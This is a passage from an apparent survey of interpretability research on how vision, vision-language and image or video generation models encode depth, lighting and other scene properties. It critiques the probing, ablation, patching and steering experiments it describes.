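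Linear probes and sparse autoencoders treat a property as a direction in feature space, along which a token can move without limit. Fel and colleagues propose instead that a token is a sum of several positions, each lying between landmarks. A token on a rabbit's ear might combine a position among animal landmarks, one among colours and one between "foreground" and "background". They call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, which is the set of all points formed by adding one point from each of several shapes.

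The idea follows from how attention works. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that sum to 1, so its output always lies inside the shape spanned by those vectors. The layer then adds up the outputs of its heads. A token's features would therefore be

h = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ, with zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1 for each i

where i runs over the few groups of landmarks in use and j over the landmarks aᵢⱼ in each group. The proof covers attention and linear steps, but a transformer layer also contains a nonlinear network that processes each token separately.

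Fel and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary. Points along a straight line between two real tokens soon lie far from any real token, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to the data. Ten landmarks per image also reconstruct that image's tokens about as well as the sparse autoencoder does. That comparison favours the landmarks, because they were chosen separately for each image, while the autoencoder uses one dictionary for all images.

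The hypothesis is consistent with linear probes predicting depth well. If depth is a mixture of a near landmark n and a far landmark f, then changing the mixture moves a token along the direction n − f, which a linear probe can read. The hypothesis matters more for editing, because a token at 0.7n + 0.3f can move towards n by at most 0.3(n − f). A larger edit takes it outside the region of real features, where later layers may respond unpredictably.

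### Size and height against true depth

Researchers can test whether a vision-language model's own answers follow depth or an image cue. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked 11 such models which of two objects was closer to the camera. They rendered rooms where they could set depth, apparent size and height in the frame separately, even when that left an object hanging above the floor.

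In one set of 500 scenes, the closer object appeared larger and lower in the image, as it usually does in photographs. In another, it appeared smaller and both objects were at the same height. In a third, it was higher and both appeared equally large. Zou and Marttinen also picked similar cases from SUN RGB-D, a collection of indoor photographs with measured depth. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing gives 50%.

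| Model | Rendered, cues correct | Rendered, size misleading | Rendered, height misleading | Photos, cues correct | Photos, size misleading | Photos, height misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4 | 50.2 | 42.8 | 89.2 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.2 | 34.6 | 45.0 | 89.2 | 75.6 | 69.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 98.6 | 42.0 | 7.4 | 86.2 | 53.1 | 46.5 |
| InternVL3-38B | 98.4 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 87.5 | 70.8 | 63.2 |
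| Gemma-4-31B | 94.6 | 32.6 | 46.8 | 86.9 | 64.1 | 52.8 |

Every model in the table does well when the cues are correct and much worse when one of them misleads. Height misleads eight of the 11 models more than size does. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 picks the lower object almost every time, regardless of which is closer. Larger models are not reliably better, and neither is a model fine-tuned for spatial reasoning.

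The drop is smaller in photographs, where the conflicts are milder. When Zou and Marttinen kept the true depths fixed and gradually enlarged or lowered the farther object, the models became steadily more likely to misidentify it as closer. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to avoid the two cues didn't help. Its accuracy fell to 45.6% with misleading size and 36.0% with misleading height.

#### The right order inside a wrong answer

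Zou and Marttinen then trained a linear probe on the models' internal features to predict which of two objects was closer. The probe's input was the difference between the two objects' average features. In the training scenes, neither size nor height predicted depth, so the probe couldn't score well by using either cue alone.

In the rendered scenes with misleading height, the probe on Qwen3-VL-8B was right 99.0% of the time, while the model's answers were right 42.8% of the time. In photographs with misleading height, the probe was right 82.6% of the time. With a plain grey image in place of the picture, the probe's accuracy fell to 63% on the rendered scenes and 40% on the photographs, so most of its information came from the image. The probe also did equally well on pairs of object types missing from its training data, so it is unlikely to have learned rules such as "cups are closer than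 sofas".

These models therefore contain a quantity that follows depth order even when size or height suggests the wrong order, though their answers often contradict it. This is the best evidence so far that the models encode more than height or size. It is less clear what the quantity responds to. The rendered rooms had fog that thickened with distance and a light mounted on the camera, so more distant objects looked paler or dimmer. A probe could reach nearly 99% accuracy by comparing the objects' brightness and contrast. The lower accuracy in photographs is probably a better guide to how well the features follow depth in ordinary scenes.

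The result also reflects the whole system more than its image encoder. In Qwen3-VL-8B, probes of the same kind scored 74.0% on the encoder's features and 99.7% at the input to the language model, after a few trained layers had converted those features. In Gemma-4-12B, depth order became almost perfectly readable only after the language model's first layer.

### One cue at a time

A related test removes cues instead of setting them against each other. Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026), in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, note that the photographs in DepthCues usually contain several cues at once. Of the 100 they labelled by hand, 60–80% contained occlusion, height in the frame, relative size and linear perspective. A model can therefore do well on such images without using the cue a task is meant to test.

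The researchers built their own dataset, O3-D, which has about 37,000 images, nearly all of them rendered. Each controlled scene contains five objects of the same kind. One is larger and farther away than the rest, or smaller and closer, so that all five look equally distant from a certain camera position. The researchers then add one or two of nine depth cues. For example, raising the camera makes farther objects appear higher in the frame, and haze makes them paler.

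The 12 vision-language models in the study got between 47% and 56% right, which is no better than guessing. The wording of the question affected their answers more than the cues did. Most of these models are older than the ones Zou and Marttinen tested, and the unusual scenes and questions may have made the task harder. The result is weak evidence about current models, which do well on simpler questions when the cues agree.

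Depth Anything V2 got 52% right with no cue, 65% with one and 74% with two. With height in the frame as the only cue, it was about 99% accurate. The objects in those images still had the same apparent size, which suggests equal distance for identical objects, so the model followed height over size, much as MonoDepth did. With relative size alone, it was about 91% accurate, so unlike MonoDepth, it doesn't ignore size.

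### Scenes with two correct depths

In all these tests, each pixel has one true depth, but a pixel that shows a garden through a window has two, that of the glass and that of the garden. Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) used such scenes in *One Scene, Two Depths* to test which depth a model predicts. They marked two points in each of 3,161 photographs containing glass and recorded which point was closer on the glass and which was closer in the scene behind it. In 1,378 photographs, the two orders were opposite, so a single depth map could match only one.

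Models trained to estimate depth differed widely on those photographs. The largest Depth Anything V1 model matched the scene behind the glass 95.2% of the time, while the largest V2 model matched the glass 65.3% of the time. The training data seem to matter, because the large indoor version of V2 matched the glass in 69.6% of cases, while the outdoor version matched the scene behind it in 63.8%.

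Xu and colleagues then ran the photographs through a filter that subtracts four times each pixel's value from the sum of its four neighbours. This removes smooth shading and leaves mainly edges and fine detail. With the filtered photographs, the largest Depth Anything V2 model matched the background 84.1% of the time, up from 34.7% with the originals. Depth Anything V1 changed much less.

The largest Depth Anything V2 model can recover most depth order from the edges that remain after filtering. On a standard test with mostly opaque scenes, it ordered 91.5% of point pairs correctly from filtered images, compared with 96.9% from ordinary ones. It therefore does not need smooth shading or overall colour to tell which point is closer in most pairs.

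The depth maps from the ordinary and filtered photographs together matched both orders in 52.2% of the conflicting cases. A single map used twice would never match both, while two random guesses would do so in 25% of cases. The result suggests that the model can produce either depth, depending on which details the image emphasises, but doesn't show that it represents both surfaces at once. Separate probes for the glass and the background, trained on the same frozen features from unfiltered photographs, would test this more directly.

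### Don't people use the same cues?

People judge depth in photographs from the same cues, so a model's reliance on them is not a fault in itself. Van Dijk and de Croon cite experiments in which people's distance estimates depended on how far an object lay below eye level, and others in which a cube's apparent size affected how far away people judged it to be, even though they did not know its true size and had other cues.

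Following the wrong cue can even be the best choice. In Zou and Marttinen's photographs, the lower of two objects was closer in 76.3% of pairs with a clear difference in height, and the larger was closer in 58.1% of pairs with a clear difference in size. Suppose that a viewer has only these two cues, that they are independent, and that they point to different objects. The odds that the lower object is closer are

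(0.763 / 0.237) ÷ (0.581 / 0.419) ≈ 2.3

or about 70%. Choosing the lower object is then the right bet, although it will be wrong in the 30% of cases that a conflict test selects.

But the probe could usually recover the correct order from the vision-language models' own features, even in the cases the models got wrong. The features therefore contained better information than height and size alone, but in those cases height or size overrode it.

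By this standard, MonoDepth's insensitivity to size was not an error. If a pasted car shrinks while its wheels stay at the same place on the road, the simplest scene consistent with the image is a smaller car at the same distance, which matches the network's output. The network did fail when the camera tilted and when an object had no dark edge beneath it. The horizon or the object's outline was still visible in those images, but the network didn't make full use of it.

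People adjust more flexibly in at least one case. Van Dijk and de Croon describe an experiment in which viewers reversed their use of height when they saw objects against a background that looked like a ceiling, where lower means farther away. One could test a DINOv2 depth probe trained on ordinary rooms the same way, using lamps that hang from the ceiling at different distances from the camera. If the probe relies only on height in the frame, it will place the distant lamps, which appear lower in the picture, too close.

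## Editing scene features inside image generators

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg also tested whether Stable Diffusion uses the depth information that their probes read. They changed the probed activations while the model generated a picture, then checked whether the finished picture had changed to match.

### Depth in a half-finished picture

The researchers generated one picture from each of 1,000 different prompts, using 15 denoising steps per picture. They discarded unsuitable pictures and kept 617, using 246 to train the probes and 371 to test them. The MiDaS labels were proportional to inverse distance.

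After five steps, the depth probes had an average error of 0.53, and the remaining ten steps lowered it only to 0.47. At step 5, the decoded image still looks mostly like noise to a person. In one example, the probe showed the layout of a hotel room at step 5, while MiDaS failed on the decoded images until step 11. That comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on activations from the same step, while MiDaS was trained on clean photographs. A fairer baseline, a probe trained on the autoencoder's activations at step 5, had an error of 0.96, so depth was much easier to read from the denoising network than from the noisy latent.

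With random weights, the error at the last step was 0.95, but part of the trained network's advantage may come from position. Unlike Sanghavi's random transformer, Stable Diffusion's U-Net adds no position vectors, so a random copy gives the probe little information about height in the frame, whereas the trained network may have learned it. The prompt may help too, since "a hotel room" already suggests a floor in the foreground and a wall behind it. Predicting the average depth at each position would show how much of the improvement comes from these simple regularities.

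### Shifting the depth map

For each test picture, the intervention had four steps:

1. Shift the picture's depth map by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and by 90 to 120 pixels vertically, in a picture 512 pixels wide, and fill the gap with the values at the map's edge.
2. Start generating again from the same prompt and the same noise.
3. During the first three denoising steps, pause at every self-attention layer and adjust its activations by gradient descent, with the probe's weights fixed, to make the probe's output match the shifted map.
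4. Let the other 12 steps run without edits, then apply MiDaS to the new picture and compare the result with the shifted map.

Five random shifts for each of the 371 pictures gave 1,855 edited pictures. Their median error was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original pictures measured against the same shifted maps. For maps scaled to variance 1, these errors would correspond to correlations with the target of about 0.80 and 0.48. Editing more than three steps did not improve the match.

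In a similar experiment, they used a second set of probes to separate the main object from its background, with labels from another network. They shifted the object's outline and edited the first five steps. They scored the results with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. The median rose from 0.46 without an edit to 0.69 with one.

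### Was it depth that changed?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the depth representation plays a causal role in generation. The experiment supports part of this conclusion by showing that the features the probes read affect where things appear in the picture. Information about the target could enter the network only through the probes, so a general disturbance of the activations can't explain why the new pictures matched the target.

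But shifting a whole depth map moves everything in it without changing the depth values. A lamp 2 metres away appears further to the left but is still 2 metres away. Maps of object categories, outlines or brightness would shift in the same way, and the outline experiment moved objects without using a graded depth map. The result is therefore as consistent with a network that stores a rough layout of the picture as with one that stores distance.

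A more direct test would be to change the lamp's depth and check whether the generator makes the lamp smaller. In an appendix, the researchers came close to this. They copied an object's depth values to a second place in the map, gave the copy increasing depth, and generated a picture each time. A second object appeared and seemed farther away as its depth increased. It also became blurred in some pictures and smaller in one. However, the researchers had already shrunk the object's outline in the target map to match perspective, so the smaller size was part of the instruction. They also built these maps by hand and show only example results, without scores.

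#### What a gradient edit changes

The edits may also have changed more than depth. Leaving aside the enlargement of the map, the gradient for one grid cell with features h, probe weights w and target depth d′ is

∂L/∂h = ℓ′(w · h − d′) · w

where ℓ′ is the slope of the Huber loss. A plain gradient step therefore moves the features along the probe's weights. In the earlier example with two mixed features, this direction changed light as well as depth.

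The researchers used Adam, an optimiser that divides each feature's gradient by a running measure of its size, so its first step moves nearly all features by the same amount, regardless of their weights in the probe. In the two-feature example, the step is proportional to (1, −1) instead of (1, −1.33), and it still lowers light by 0.71 for every unit of depth it adds. Stable Diffusion's self-attention layers have between 320 and 1,280 features per cell, so an edit can move many features that barely affect the depth reading. The reported scores measure only the match with the target, not whether the lighting, colours or objects stayed the same.

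#### MiDaS as teacher and judge

MiDaS supplied the training labels, the target maps and the final score, so the score has the same weakness as the labels. If an edit adds a cue that MiDaS confuses with distance, the edit will score as a success. A second depth network or human judges would have made the score more independent.

The only baseline was no edit. Random edits of the same size would be a useful check, but they probably wouldn't match the target, since it reached the network through the probes. A harder control would use probes trained on object categories to shift a category map, then measure whether the depth map follows equally well. If it did, the result would not show that depth has a special role. Comparing edits along the probe's weights with edits along its activation pattern would also help.

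### A ball that rolls the other way

Later work by Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, applies some of these controls to video generators. They used a physics simulator to render videos of rolling, colliding and falling balls, so they knew the true value of every quantity. They probed three generators that continue a video from its first frame: Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. For comparison, they also fitted each probe to the generator's noisy input. When that input was equal parts signal and noise, the probe on Wan 2.1's activations predicted the strength of gravity with an average R² of 0.92, which was 0.65 higher than the probe on the input. The generator had therefore combined information from several frames into a form that a linear probe could read.

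To test whether the generators use such information, the researchers chose videos in which the ball rolled left and pushed the activations towards the probe's direction for "right". They did this only in the early, noisy part of generation. In all three generators, this reversed the ball's motion more often than a prompt asking for a ball that rolls right did. The prompt succeeded in 30% of cases for Wan 2.1 and in less than 5% for the other two. Pushing towards "left" never made a ball roll right, so the reversals were not a side effect of disturbing the activations.

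This result is better controlled than the one for Stable Diffusion, but it has a similar weakness. The probe used for steering had a separate weight vector for each token, and each token belongs to one place in one group of frames. Steering with this probe could therefore put something ball-like on the right in the later frames directly, without changing a general variable for direction. Applying a single vector to all tokens did not steer the ball.

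Kneifl and colleagues could not steer the other quantities, including gravity, although their probes read several of them very accurately. This doesn't show that the generators don't use gravity, because the accurate probes worked on averages over many tokens, which are hard to turn into an edit, and 200 videos per scenario were too few to train full-size probes for the other quantities. Ding also found a gap between reading and steering in PixArt-α, where edits to the camera direction changed the objects but hardly turned the view.

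### Generators that draw depth and albedo

Some researchers get scene properties out of a generator by making it draw them. Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, worked with StyleGAN, an older kind of generator that turns a code w into an image G(w) in a single pass. Their version had learned to generate bedrooms. For each property c, they looked for one fixed offset d_c such that

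G(w + d_c) ≈ the map of property c for the picture G(w)

The offset is the same for every bedroom, and the generator's weights don't change. To find the offset, the researchers compared the generator's output with maps from existing networks for depth, surface normals, albedo and shading. They typically used about 2,000 pictures, though 200 were often enough, and the search took less than two minutes.

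With the depth offset, StyleGAN's maps differed from those of ZoeDepth, an existing depth network, by an average of 0.102. Four other depth networks differed from ZoeDepth by 0.124 to 0.139. But there were no true depths to compare with, and StyleGAN had an advantage because the search had fitted its offset to ZoeDepth's maps. The depth result mostly shows that one offset is enough to imitate ZoeDepth on bedroom images. StyleGAN's surface normals were less accurate than those of the networks compared with it.

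Bhattad and colleagues also tested whether offsets could make StyleGAN perform every image operation. They searched for an offset that would swap the left and right halves of the picture and found none. This rules out that idea, but it is a weak control because swapping halves moves information across the whole picture, while a depth map keeps every object in place. An arbitrary recolouring that also keeps the layout would be a fairer control.

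The researchers generated 214 scenes under 16 lighting conditions each and computed surface normals for each image. The normals from existing networks changed by an average of 8° with the lighting, while StyleGAN's changed much less. Multiplying StyleGAN's albedo and shading maps also gave roughly the original image, although the researchers had searched separately for the offsets that produce the two maps. Both results would be expected if StyleGAN's latent code represented surfaces separately from lighting. However, the relighting method used albedo and shading to find its edits, so some of this stability may come from how it chose them.

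#### Small adapters for larger generators

Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models: What Do They Know?*, extended the idea to Stable Diffusion and other generators. They used LoRA, a method that leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, U and V. For an input a, the layer's output becomes

o = W a + U V a

A separate adapter for each property makes Stable Diffusion output a map of normals, depth, albedo or shading instead of a picture. At the usual setting, each adapter adds only 0.17% to the model's parameters. The same training on a network with random weights gave poor maps, so the adapters depend on what the generator had already learned.

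It is less clear whether the adapters extract finished maps or compute them from other features. The table shows the average surface normal error, in degrees, for different numbers of labelled images.

| Labelled images | Linear probe | LoRA adapter | Retraining the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 29.1 | 27.7 | 34.4 |
| 1,000 | 28.5 | 22.2 | 25.2 |
| 4,000 | 28.5 | 20.3 | 28.0 |
| 16,000 | 28.2 | 21.3 | 27.4 |

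Du and colleagues interpret the adapter's lead as a sign that the information is spread across many layers, where a probe on one layer can't reach it. But the adapter's lead is small with 250 images. With 4,000, the adapter improves by more than 7°, while the linear probe barely improves. An adapter in the attention layers changes how the network combines information, so some of this improvement may come from new computation.

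They also report that better generators give better maps. Across three face generators, the error in the normals falls from 20.0° to 15.3° as picture quality rises, but the shading error rises from 0.0106 to 0.0125. They acknowledge that it is unclear how generators use this information when they make a picture.

### Pictures that break the rules of perspective

If a generator used accurate scene variables to draw a picture, parallel edges should converge correctly and shadows should agree with the light. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) tested whether generated pictures have the same geometry as photographs by training three classifiers to tell the two apart without seeing the pixels. One classifier received line segments, another the outlines of objects and their shadows, and the third perspective fields, which give each pixel's orientation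 relative to the horizon and the vanishing points.

Generated pictures can also have telltale textures, which might affect the detected lines or shadows. The researchers therefore trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels and selected the pictures on which it did no better than guessing. On these, the line classifier reached an AUC of 0.82 for indoor scenes, and the perspective-field classifier reached 0.84 for outdoor scenes. Across all the test sets in the main comparison, AUCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.97. The classifiers were trained on pictures from one generator, Kandinsky 3. They also worked on pictures from DALL-E 3, Adobe Firefly, PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion XL, but not on those from DeepFloyd.

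Generated images can differ from photographs without containing errors. A generator that produces mostly frontal views or tidy rooms would produce unusual sets of lines even if the perspective were correct. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistics of the lines and shadows separate generated images from photographs better than chance, though not as well as the classifiers. Their examples include clear mistakes, such as two chairs whose shadows imply different light sources, but the classifiers' scores don't show how common such mistakes are.

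Errors like these can occur even when depth probes perform well. Many of Stable Diffusion's self-attention layers use a grid of 16 by 16 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. If a wall edge 300 pixels long points 3° away from its vanishing point, its far end is off by about 16 pixels, or half a cell. A depth map at that resolution would hardly change, but the perspective would be wrong. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that correct perspective requires close coordination across the whole picture, and that generators will need structural changes, not just more data, to get it right.

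#### A chessboard on the floor

Newer systems do better on at least one exact test. Rückerl (2026), in *The Camera Inside the Editor*, asked models that edit images to cover the floor of a room with a black-and-white checkerboard. The edges of the tiles form two sets of parallel lines, each with its own vanishing point. The line through these two points, v₁ and v₂, is the horizon. With p as the centre of the image, the focal length f follows from

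f² = −(v₁ − p) · (v₂ − p)

For example, if the horizon passes through the image centre and the vanishing points lie 700 pixels to the left of the centre and 1,400 pixels to the right, the focal length f is about 990 pixels. The painted floor is therefore enough to recover the camera implicit in the edit, without access to the editor's activations.

Rückerl tested the method on rooms rendered with 120 known cameras. The table gives typical errors, and its last column shows how strongly the painted perspective responds to the real focal length (1 is correct, 0 means no response).

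| Floor drawn by | Pitch error | Roll error | Focal length error | Response to focal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The renderer (control) | 0.1° | 0.1° | 0.7% | 0.99 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 0.8° | 0.7° | 6% | 0.81 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 2.1° | 2.5° | about 25% | 0.43 |
| LongCat-Image-Edit | 3.6° | 3.1° | about 15% | 0.34 |

Qwen's tile edges typically point to within 0.26° of their vanishing points, excluding edges that miss by more than 1.5°. Its errors are also systematic. It gives the floor only 71% of the camera's sideways tilt, and it draws scenes taken with a long lens as if the focal length were closer to 30 millimetres. The floor can then be correct in itself but inconsistent with the rest of the room.

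When Rückerl asked the Qwen editor to draw the horizon, it drew a level line through the middle of the image. But the perspective of the floors it painted implied a horizon in about the right place, so the editor can use the camera's angle when painting even though it can't mark the horizon on request.

Rückerl's test measures how well an image editor continues the perspective already present in its input. A text-to-image generator has to create a single perspective and keep it consistent across the whole picture, which may be harder. Researchers were still working on tools to repair generated pictures at the end of 2025, when *ControlVP* (2025) introduced an interactive method for making vanishing points consistent.

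### When the training data contain the change

*Latent Intrinsics Emerge from Training to Relight* (2024) presents a network trained on images of 1,015 indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 different lights. The camera and objects stay in place within each scene, so only the lighting changes.

The network's encoder splits each photograph into feature maps S, meant to describe the scene, and a code L of 16 numbers, meant to describe the light. Training takes two photographs of the same scene under different lights, combines S from the first with L from the second, and requires the decoder to reproduce the second. Another part of the loss keeps S similar across the two photographs. Training uses no labels for light or albedo.

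The light code could cheat by carrying a small copy of the second photograph. To prevent this, it can affect the decoder's features F only through

F × (1 + α · tanh(MLP(L)))

with α = 0.005. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the code can change each feature by at most 0.5%, so it has to act over many places at once, as room lighting does.

After training, the light code L can come from a different scene. The researchers combined S from one room with L from another, then compared the result with a real photograph of the first room under the second room's light. The error was 0.297, compared with 0.384 for the unedited photograph. Without the limit on the light code, the error rose to 0.471, which is worse than not relighting. An earlier network that used labels for the lights did slightly better, at 0.288, but did worse once the researchers corrected overall colour shifts.

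Setting α to zero turns off the light code and gives a picture that resembles an albedo map. These maps differed 29.0% of the time from a standard set of human judgments about which of two points has the lighter surface. Tuning the threshold for calling two points equally light reduced this to 19.1%, and smoothing the maps as well reduced it to 15.8%, slightly better than the best supervised method in the comparison. The network had no albedo labels, but the threshold depended on human judgments.

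This is close to the editing test for a scene variable, because the researchers changed the light code and compared the output with a photograph of the real change. But the test uses only 25 fixed lights, so similar patterns of brightness recur from room to room, and a code for "bright on the left" could account for much of the match. Every photograph also includes a chrome ball, which reflects the light sources and makes the lighting easier to infer. The network also switched on bedside lamps plausibly in pictures from other sources, which had no ball, but the only evidence for this is examples.

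LumiNet, a 2025 system cited by *SyncLight* (2026), combines latent intrinsics with a diffusion model. The factors this approach can separate still depend on the extra training data. In the original network's training data, only the lighting changed within each scene, so the network learned to separate lighting from everything else but was not trained to separate depth from albedo within S. Doing so with the same method would require photographs of rooms where the lamp had been moved or the wall repainted while the lighting stayed the same.

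## Editing spatial features inside recognition and vision-language models

Image classifiers and vision-language models don't generate images, so researchers judge an edit by how it changes the model's output, which is a label or an answer to a question. They can also apply a probe to a later layer, which tests the edit's effect on internal features rather than on the output.

### Three edits along a direction

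Let h be a token's features and v̂ a direction of length 1 in feature space, such as a depth probe's weights divided by their length. The token's amount along that direction is h · v̂. *Ablation* removes it:

h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

*Single-direction patching* replaces it with the amount from a token g in another image:

h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂ + (g · v̂) v̂

*Steering* adds a multiple of some vector v, whatever the token held before:

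h′ = h + αv

Suppose a lamp's token has a value of 3 along the depth direction and a distant wall's token has 5. Ablation sets the lamp token's value to 0, patching in the wall's value sets it to 5, and steering by one unit raises it to 4. If the direction comes from a probe's weights, any of these edits may also change the lighting, as in the earlier example with two mixed features.

### Removing the depth direction from a classifier

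Sanghavi tried ablation and patching on the ViT-B/16 classifier. For the ablation, Sanghavi removed the direction of each layer's linear depth probe from the patch tokens and ran the same probe again. Sanghavi then did the same with ten random directions. The table shows the average depth error in metres.

| Features | Before | Depth direction removed | Increase | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
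| Input embedding | 1.127 | 2.850 | 153% | 1.228 |
| Layer 5 | 0.875 | 2.291 | 162% | 0.874 |
| Layer 6 | 0.878 | 1.305 | 49% | 0.892 |
| Layer 8 | 0.875 | 1.601 | 83% | 0.874 |
| Layer 12 | 0.992 | 2.331 | 135% | 0.992 |

Across all 13 sets of features, the error rose by 49% to 165%. Removing a random direction changed the error by less than 1% at layers 5, 8 and 12, but by about 2% at layer 6 and 9% at the input embedding. Sanghavi concludes that the model concentrates depth in a single direction.

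As when Zhou and colleagues removed their probe's main directions, a large increase was almost inevitable. The algebra shows why. The probe computes w · h + b, and the removed direction is v̂ = w/|w|, so after the ablation it computes

w · h′ + b = w · h − (h · v̂)(w · v̂) + b = w · h − w · h + b = b

The probe now gives the same depth, b, for every patch of every image. Any linear probe would do this, even one trained on shuffled labels. The new error depends only on how far b is from the true depths. If b were zero, the error would equal the average depth of the test rooms. The smaller increase in error at layer 6 is therefore not evidence for Sanghavi's suggestion that this layer spreads depth over more directions.

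The random directions are a weak control for a similar reason. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the probe's weights, so removing it hardly affects the probe, regardless of what information the probe uses.

Sanghavi also removed the depth direction gradually, found that the error rose smoothly, and offers this as an answer to the charge of circularity. But for any linear probe, removing a fraction α of the direction leaves a prediction of (1 − α) w · h + b, which moves steadily towards b. Sanghavi acknowledges in the paper's limitations that the ablation shows what matters to the probe, not whether the model uses depth to classify.

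### Refitting the probe after the edit

A better test is to train a new probe on the edited features. Take a probe that computes 0.4h₁ + 0.3h₂ + 1 and two tokens with two features each:

| | Lamp | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| Original features | (3, 1) | (6, 2) |
| Original probe | 2.5 m | 4 m |
| Features after ablation | (0.6, −0.8) | (1.2, −1.6) |
| Original probe after ablation | 1 m | 1 m |
| Refitted probe, 0.9h₁ − 1.2h₂ + 1 | 2.5 m | 4 m |

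The ablation disables the original probe, but the remaining features still distinguish the lamp from the wall. If a refitted probe on Sanghavi's classifier had also failed, that would have been evidence that the classifier encodes depth along a single direction.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) fit a linear classifier for a property, remove the directions it uses from the features, and repeat until a new classifier's accuracy is within one percentage point of that from always guessing the most common label. Then they pass the edited features to the rest of the model and measure how well it still does its own task. They tested BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. With unedited features from sentences with no hidden words, BERT identified about 94% of the words correctly.

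| Property removed | Probe accuracy before (%) | Commonest label (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after (%) | After removing as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

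A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removal. Removing random directions is a useful control here, because removing 585 of 768 directions would hurt any model.

Removing one property can also remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the true value of the property back to the model and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for fine part-of-speech labels but only to 73.8% for labels of grammatical relations, so in the second case the removal had also deleted other information.

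A researcher could apply the method to an image classifier by removing depth information until a retrained probe predicted depth no better than a constant guess, then counting how many labels changed. This would also remove much of the information about height in the frame, which a probe can use to partly predict depth even in a network with random weights. Giving the patches' positions back to the model would show how many of the label changes came from losing that position information.

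### Patching depth from one image into another

For the patching experiment, Sanghavi chose 20 pairs of images with very different depths. At one layer, he replaced the depth component of the first image's tokens with that of the second image's. Probes on later layers then measured how far the depth readings had moved towards those of the second image, on a scale where 1 is a complete shift.

| Layer patched | One layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later | After layer 12 |
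|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

A patch at layer 8 keeps 76% of its effect one layer later. Sanghavi interprets the decline as a sign that each layer partly recomputes depth, and that the signal is most stable in the middle layers.

The decline could also come from the probes, because each layer has its own probe with its own weights. A transformer layer adds its output to the existing token, so the patched amount stays in the token unless a later layer cancels it, but the next probe may read along a slightly different direction. If that probe's weights had the same length as the first probe's and lay at a 40° angle to them, its reading would shift by 77% as much as the first probe's, even if the layer in between did nothing. Sanghavi doesn't report the angles between the probes, which would show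 how much of the decline comes from this difference in direction.

Neither experiment measured the classifier's labels. Removing the depth direction after layer 12 raised the probe's error by 135%, but it could not have changed any label, because this kind of classifier computes its label from the class token and Sanghavi edited only the patch tokens.

#### Patches that find too much

Even when an experiment measures the model's own output, a patch can create an effect that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls illusory. Let u be a direction that differs between two inputs but that no later layer uses, and let d be one that affects the output but has the same value for both inputs. Patching either one alone leaves the output unchanged, but patching along their average direction, (u + d)/√2, can change it. If the inputs have 0 and 2 units of u, and none of d, patching from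 the second into the first adds one unit of each. The token then has an amount of d that neither input produced, which changes the output.

Researchers can compare such a patch with one that replaces the token's entire features. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove for language models that when a small change is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. If replacing everything moves the output by 1 and replacing a single direction moves it by 3, the remaining directions must move it by −2. They found such a case in a small language model, where a direction trained to change the answer moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole state did. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole state removed most of the excess. A larger effect is therefore not necessarily better evidence that a direction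 carries the property, so it helps to report both effects when patching depth.

### Counting objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, patched whole tokens in a vision transformer and measured its answers. They trained the transformer to count from one to ten black squares and bars on a white grid, which it did perfectly. Each experiment took two images, usually one with two objects and one from which they had erased an object, and copied a token from one run into the same place in the other:

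hₜ,ᵢ ← hₛ,ᵢ

where s is the source image, t the target image and i the token. They also trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens.

In early layers, copying the missing object's token into the one-object image changed the answer from one to two. In middle layers, even copying the token of the object that appeared in both images had the same effect. That token evidently held some information about the rest of the image, although a probe on object tokens at those layers decoded the count poorly.

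In the last layers, by contrast, a probe could read the count from an object's token more than 90% of the time, but copying that token no longer affected the answer. A probe could also read the count from the class token with over 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still updating the class token in the middle layers, so a copied value doesn't last.

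The middle-layer tokens hold only part of the count. When the researchers copied a bar's token from a three-object image into an image with the bar alone, the model's answer rose to two but never to three. With four objects, copying the bar and one square briefly gave three, but copying the bar and two squares never gave four.

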